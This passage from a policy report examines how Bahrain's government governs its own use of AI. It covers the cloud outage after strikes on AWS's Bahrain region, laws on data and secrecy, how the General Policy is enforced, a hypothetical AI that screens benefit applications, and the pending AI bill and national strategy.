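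Disruption at AWS in 2026 showed the risk of the government's reliance on one supplier. At the start of March, during the Iran war, a drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). On 24 March, The Peninsula's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a new or continuing disruption in AWS's Bahrain region, which the company confirmed. Journalists in the country could not open the government's portal for online procedures or several other services. The AWS disruption probably explains these outages, given how much of the government depends on the company.

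Another Iranian strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operations around the start of April, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Cabral (2026), in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, reported that AWS gave up on restoring the region in September. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that the strikes had damaged several of the region's "availability zones". These are separate groups of data centres, which customers use as backups for one another. Some customers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates lost data permanently, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

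The government does not appear to have announced whether it was one of them, how long its services were down or where its systems run now. It must have restored many services by the middle of the year, when officials were again promoting more than 800 online services.

The cloud policy should have limited the damage. It makes each entity responsible for a backup plan that keeps services running in an emergency and prevents permanent loss of government data, with copies across two regions. An entity that followed this could restart from the other region, but one that relied on several zones within Bahrain may have thought it was safe and lost all its data.

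The strikes are also a good argument for the policy's position against data residency, because a rule that kept every copy in Bahrain would have left them all within range of the same drones. AWS was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere, but moving personal data abroad falls under the PDPL's transfer rules, and Article 13 has no general exception for war or disaster. A hospital could perhaps argue that it was protecting patients' vital interests. A licensing office would probably need to send the data to a listed country or get the regulator's permission, and it would be much better to get that permission before an emergency.

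If an AI assistant runs in the same cloud as the services it explains, a cloud outage would take down both when people most needed to know what to do. Ministries that use such an assistant to take over the work of counter staff would be wise to keep some of those staff.

### Which data can go into a model?

Although much of the government runs in the cloud, the General Policy does not list the cloud-first policy among its sources. It cites *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018), which covers cloud services for foreign customers. Under the decree, data that a foreign organisation stores in a Bahraini data centre remain subject to the laws and courts of its home country, provided the Cabinet has designated both the country and the data centre. The law firm Al Tamimi compares the idea to an embassy and cites the servers that Estonia keeps in Luxembourg.

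The decree also covers "computational results" that a customer gets from the service. If a foreign bank trained a model in a designated data centre, the bank's home courts would probably have jurisdiction over both the training data and the model. But a Bahraini ministry is not a foreign party, so the decree doesn't govern what the ministry does with its own data. The General Policy may list the decree simply because it is a cloud law, but the cloud-first policy would have been more useful to officials.

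The law on state documents matters far more to them. The Arabic text in the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *قانون رقم (16) لسنة 2014 بشأن حماية معلومات ووثائق الدولة* (2014) has three levels of secrecy, which depend on the harm that disclosure would do:

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Maximum prison term for copying or storing it outside the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | A threat to the state's safety, or serious damage to its security or interests | 10 years |
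| Secret | Damage to the state's security or interests | 10 years |
| Restricted | Limited damage to the state's security or interests | 7 years |

The ban applies to officials who act without a legitimate reason. An official who pasted a restricted memo into a public chatbot for a summary would probably break it, because the text would end up on a company's servers. An approved government cloud contract may well count as a legitimate reason, but the law predates the cloud-first policy and doesn't settle the question. A ministry that wanted to train a model on classified files would also have to make sure the model could not repeat them to staff without clearance.

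All other state documents are "ordinary", but not automatically public. Officials must protect them from loss and tampering and may not reveal them to people they don't concern. Those who break this rule can face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 100 dinars. Even a routine internal memo is therefore unsuitable for entering into a chatbot outside the government's control.

In September 2023 the king added a data backup scheme to this law. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *مرسوم بقانون رقم (14) لسنة 2023* (2023) requires a national data centre to keep copies of all electronically stored state information, update them in real time and connect to every national database. The king is to name the body in charge by royal order. Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2024) reported that the Shura Council, parliament's upper house, approved the decree unanimously.

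If the centre was working by March 2026 and was outside the damaged AWS region, the government should have had a copy of everything it lost. It is not clear whether either was true. The centre would also be the country's most attractive source of AI training data, since it would hold nearly all of the state's records. The duty to keep a copy does not permit anyone to train on it, and linking personal files for a new purpose would still need approval under the PDPL.

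The safest data for a model is what the government has already published. iGA's *Open Government Data Policy* (2025), which has the same date as the General Policy, makes public datasets open by default unless they contain sensitive, private or confidential information. Anyone may reuse them, including commercially, under the government's licence. The policy requires machine-readable formats and asks the iGA to track changes to each dataset, so a developer could check which version a model was trained on. It also says it complements the government's AI plans.

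Government entities publish the data with disclaimers, so a company whose model fails because of a wrong figure probably can't recover its losses from them. Datasets that look anonymous can also identify people when combined. For example, someone might identify patients by matching a table of rare illnesses by district with a table of ages and nationalities. Under the PDPL, whether data is personal depends on all the means a controller has for identifying someone, so the combined data could count as personal even if neither table did alone.

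Open data are mostly statistics, however, and some AI tools need individual records, such as the licence applications they check. Many useful government systems would need one ministry to use another's records, which are too private to publish but not secret enough to classify. Bahrain planned a National Data Sharing Framework for 2026, and UNESCO's Lidia Brito, in her foreword to the readiness report, listed speeding it up among the country's remaining challenges. The government does not appear to have published the framework yet. Until it does, ministries that want to pool records for an AI project have to work out the terms themselves, and ask the Justice Ministry for permission if the records are personal and the ministries collected them for different purposes.

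## How far does the guidance bind government bodies?

The General Policy is an internal government order. Ministries have to follow it, but citizens can't force them to, and the policy specifies no penalty for a ministry that ignores it. Anyone harmed by a ministry's AI has to rely mostly on older laws.

### "Must" and "should"

Section 8 of the General Policy requires all government entities to comply from 20 May 2025, the day the MCICT approved it. The individual rules are worded less strictly. Of the ten rules in the last three pillars, on adoption, education and cooperation, two use "must", seven use "should", and one assigns a responsibility without using either word.

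Officials could read "should" in two ways. In technical standards, it normally marks a recommendation, which people can depart from for a good reason. On that reading, most of the ten rules are advice. But section 8 covers the whole policy, and the policy's exemption procedure would have little purpose if ministries were already free to skip most of the rules. The stricter reading, that the rules are binding, is probably the better one, so a ministry that can't follow a "should" ought to ask for an exemption.

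### Who makes a ministry comply?

The MCICT directs government entities to comply, the iGA supervises them, and the ICTGC decides on exemption requests. The MCICT has the most authority because ministers sit on it.

The policy sets no deadline for reporting to the iGA and creates no public register of AI systems, so the iGA could miss a tool that a ministry never reported. More reporting may take place inside government. Radhi, Alali and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide by Bahraini lawyers, write that government entities may have to report on and document their AI under the policy and related procedures.

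The iGA also has to supervise tools it built, such as Data Talk, and the AI of the Interior Ministry, whose minister it answers to. The ICTGC may have good reasons to exempt some police systems from some rules, but without a register the public could not easily learn that it had.

The government's strongest means of enforcing the guidance is probably its control over IT projects. According to the Kingdom of Bahrain, the ICTGC monitors government spending on IT, approves strategic projects and sets technology standards. A Deputy Prime Minister created the committee by resolution when he chaired the former Supreme Committee for ICT, so this power doesn't seem to depend on the General Policy. If a ministry wants a large AI system, the committee can refuse to approve it until the ministry explains how it will test the system and who will review the system's decisions.

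The committee's leverage is greatest before a project starts, when nobody knows how the system will behave in use. It also covers only "strategic" projects, and a lot of AI is too cheap to count as one. An office might switch on an AI feature in software it already pays for, or adopt a prototype that students built for almost nothing. Because the committee's job includes keeping costs down, it could favor a cheap tool with little testing over an expensive one with a lot.

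The policy has no penalty for using AI badly, and ministries also have a reason to adopt it quickly. The government's eGovernment Excellence Award has a category for the best use of AI, according to Bahrain.bh.

### Law, instruction or advice?

The documents that apply to a ministry's AI differ a lot in force:

| Document | Force | Who can act if a ministry ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| PDPL | Law | The regulator, the courts and, for some rights, the person affected |
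| General Policy | Instruction within government | The MCICT and the iGA |
| GCC manual | Voluntary guidance, which the General Policy tells government entities to follow | Nobody directly |

If the ICTGC exempted a ministry from part of the General Policy, the ministry would still have to follow the law and would need a legal ground for using people's data.

The GCC manual is more binding in Bahrain than its title suggests. According to the Information & eGovernment Authority, the General Policy requires officials to comply with the manual, so an official who disregards it is probably breaching the policy. A breach would be difficult to prove, however, because the manual sets out values such as human dignity, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a chatbot had respected them.

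Section 3 of the policy limits it to government entities, and Radhi and colleagues also treat it as internal government guidance. Bahrain.bh is therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, in describing it as guidelines for AI in both the public and private sectors. The mistake may have arisen because, according to the Kingdom of Bahrain, the policy's intended readers include companies, academics and citizens. A bank might learn something from the policy but doesn't have to obey it. A company that sells AI to a ministry is bound only if the ministry writes the rules into the contract, which it would be wise to do.

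### A ministry that screens benefit applications

Suppose a ministry pays a benefit to low-income families and receives more applications than its staff can read. It wants an AI system to sort the applications into likely approvals and likely refusals.

A ministry would first take its idea for an AI project to the iGA and, if the project counted as strategic, get the ICTGC's approval. If it bought the system from a company, it would also follow the procurement guidelines.

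The ministry can probably process the applications themselves without much trouble, because it needs the information to carry out its legal duty to pay the benefit. But an applicant's form may be out of date or untrue, so the ministry will want to check it against other agencies' records of wages and property. If the system links those files automatically, the ministry must first get written approval from the data protection regulator. Linking them without approval is a crime, and no committee in the IT hierarchy can waive the requirement.

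The ministry must then decide how much to leave to the software. The General Policy reserves "important matters" for humans, and a payment that covers a family's rent surely counts as one. An official should therefore make the decision, at least whenever the system suggests a refusal. It makes sense for staff to spend most of their time on refusals, because wrongly refusing a payment can leave children without enough to eat, which is worse than the state losing some money on a wrong approval.

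Once the system is running, the ministry should audit it, because it has no other way to learn how many refusals are wrong. One good method would be to give 200 refused applications each month to staff who can't see what the system suggested. If the staff would have approved ten of them, about 5 per cent of refusals are wrong. With 4,000 refusals a year, that would be 200 families. The ministry could then decide whether to fix the system or switch it off.

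If the system relies on an old wage record and the ministry refuses a woman who has since lost her job, the General Policy gives her no way to complain. She could quote the policy in a letter, and a judge might accept it as evidence of how a careful ministry behaves, but it doesn't clearly give her any rights.

The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) gives an applicant more rights than the guidance does. She can ask which data a ministry holds about her, and if its system refused her application on its own, she can demand that the ministry reconsider. She probably can't demand this if an official signed the refusal, even after only a few seconds' thought.

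Her best option may be to have the wage record corrected and then apply again. The Kingdom of Bahrain lists correction among people's rights under the law. This only works if the mistake is in the data. If the system has learned to give lower scores to people from her district, the refusal could be unfair even if all her records are accurate.

She could also appeal against the refusal itself. The Kingdom of Bahrain writes in the readiness report that citizens can do this through "established legal and administrative processes", but doesn't specify them. Another option might be to complain through Tawasul, the government's service for citizens' inquiries. The government counts Tawasul among its AI-enabled services, so AI might also be involved in handling her complaint.

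### Is anyone checking?

The government's readiness report contains no list of AI systems that ministries had audited, with the faults they found and fixed, and no count of audits, exemptions or rejected projects. Such a list would be the best evidence that the policy works, and the report would be a natural place for it, since it came out six months after the policy took effect.

The assessment would have been a poor test of compliance. The iGA held a workshop for its own staff in December 2024 and another for nearly 50 government entities in January 2025. It then sent out two forms. One asked the iGA about data infrastructure, digitalisation and readiness for AI, and the other asked each entity about its own sector. Two surveys followed, on infrastructure, policy, training needs and ethics. The government combined the answers with further research, including a few interviews.

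Much of this work came before the General Policy. One passage in the readiness report describes a government AI policy as still in development and due in 2025, although others discuss its launch. The ministries also assessed themselves, and the iGA, which supervises the policy and had its own form to fill in, collected their answers. Ministries may be reluctant to report problems to their supervisor.

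The report's admissions about weak coordination and limited knowledge of AI are more believable because the iGA had little to gain from them. The ministries' trouble with the AI questionnaire also made it hard to judge each sector's progress. A ministry that can't easily complete such a form will probably struggle to audit an AI system.

Staffing may improve. The Kingdom of Bahrain says the government has created its first "AI Specialist" and "Senior AI Specialist" posts, but does not say how many people hold them.

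The Kingdom of Bahrain also claims that the public can read regular reports on data usage and the performance of AI systems, but it gives no example. If these reports exist, they would answer many of the questions about Data Talk and the building-violation system, and the government should link to them from the national portal's AI page.

The closest thing to an outside check in the readiness report is the ISO 42001 certificate held by the Nasser Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Centre, which builds AI for government and industry. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and to be certified an organisation has to show an auditor that it has proper procedures. The certificate is too weak to support the Kingdom of Bahrain's conclusion that government and industry can trust the AI used across various sectors, because it is not evidence about any ministry's system,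 and good procedures can still produce a bad model.

### A firmer order for prosecutors

Bahrain's prosecutors have a more direct instruction. In Resolution No. 13 of 2024, the attorney general, Ali Al-Buainain, ordered them to apply a separate ethics document that the Public Prosecution had drafted for the Gulf. The document has 19 articles and eight core principles, according to The Daily Tribune. The principles include fairness, transparency, data security and human oversight of AI-generated decisions and verdicts. The document also calls for continuing evaluation of the systems.

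The newspaper reports that the resolution applies to public prosecutions across the GCC, but a Bahraini official presumably can't give orders to prosecutors in Kuwait or Oman, so the resolution probably binds only those in Bahrain.

The order should be easier to enforce than the General Policy because prosecutors belong to a single hierarchy under the attorney general. If a prosecutor relied on an AI summary of a witness statement without reading the original, a superior could reassign the case. The iGA has no such power over the Ministry of Health. The Public Prosecution also set up a team of prosecutors and IT experts to study how it should use AI and to organise training. That team drafted the document, so at least some of the people who must follow the rules understand them.

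The newspaper doesn't mention a penalty for prosecutors who break the rules, or a right for defendants to know that AI played a part in their case. If the rules don't include that right, the omission is serious, because defendants have more to lose than almost anyone else who deals with the government.

### The draft AI law

A law could give people the rights that the General Policy doesn't. Bahrain has been working on one since five members of the Shura Council proposed it in 2024. The council approved their 38-article proposal, probably around the end of April that year. Gulf Daily News reported a unanimous vote, but The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* recorded one dissenter, Bassam Albinmohamed. The government then had six months to turn the proposal into a bill and send it to parliament.

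The government had reservations about the AI regulation bill and argued in a letter to parliament that existing laws already achieve many of its aims, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*. It wanted more research first, and suggested a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision.

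The government's argument is reasonable for crimes, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. In November 2026, the Interior Ministry similarly told the Shura Council that existing laws criminalise deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), according to Akhbar Al Khaleej. The argument is weaker for the government's own AI, because the PDPL's right to a human decision has gaps that a sandbox would not fill.

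Newspapers and officials have described the penalties very differently. Gulf Daily News reported at least three years in prison or a fine of up to 2,000 dinars (about $5,300). The Kingdom of Bahrain put the maximum fine at 20,000 dinars in November 2025. The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for 'misusing' AI* described a bill before the lower house's legal committee with prison terms of up to ten years, and up to five for people whose AI tools spread falsehoods or tamper with data. That bill may be a later version of the Shura Council's proposal or a different one.

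In the most recent description of the draft law, Dalal Al Zayed, one of its five original sponsors, told Al Bilad in July 2026 that it has a chapter on penalties. These range from a warning to criminal punishment, and include loss of a licence and fines that rise with the seriousness of the offence. Gulf Daily News reports that she has also said the law will draw on the European framework and a model law for Arab countries. If it copied the EU's levels of risk, officials would get the guidance on "important matters" that the General Policy lacks.

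Legislators were still debating the law on 11 October 2026, according to Gulf Daily News' *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026). There is no sign that it has passed since.

It is also unclear whether the law would cover ministries. The Kingdom of Bahrain describes a new AI unit that would coordinate government entities and monitor compliance, so the drafters evidently had the public sector in mind. People could claim compensation from the "owners or operators" of a system that harmed them, and a ministry can be either. But the penalties seem to be written for companies, since taking away a licence would make little sense for a ministry.

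The bill would ban AI that creates "unfair evaluations" and let the woman who lost her benefit claim compensation for the damage. Unlike the right to reconsideration under the PDPL, the ban might protect her even if an official had signed the refusal. But the law will not help her if its final version exempts government entities.

### The missing strategy

The National AI Strategy is meant to set Bahrain's long-term goals for AI, with measurable targets and a timetable. The iGA discussed a draft with other government bodies at a workshop on 9 and 10 September 2025 and planned further talks on sectors such as health and transport. The Kingdom of Bahrain expected the strategy to be ready for publication by December 2025.

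On 24 December, the steering committee for the National Digital Economy Strategy reviewed that strategy's progress. iGA's *National Digital Economy Strategy Steering Committee holds 4th meeting* (2025) reports that the government had completed seven of the digital economy strategy's initiatives and that others faced "certain challenges", but doesn't mention the AI strategy. This omission is weak evidence that the AI strategy was delayed, since the meeting was about a different plan. It is unclear whether the government has published the AI strategy since then.

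The government's own wording makes it harder to tell whether the strategy is finished. In November 2025, Bahrain.bh was already calling it a "visionary roadmap", as if it were complete. Parts of the readiness report discuss its contents in the present tense, while others call it a draft. An official who couldn't find the finished strategy could easily assume that it existed.

A published strategy would help ministries decide which projects to start, but it would probably not give citizens any new rights. If the AI bill passes, the Cabinet will have a legal duty to develop a national strategy.
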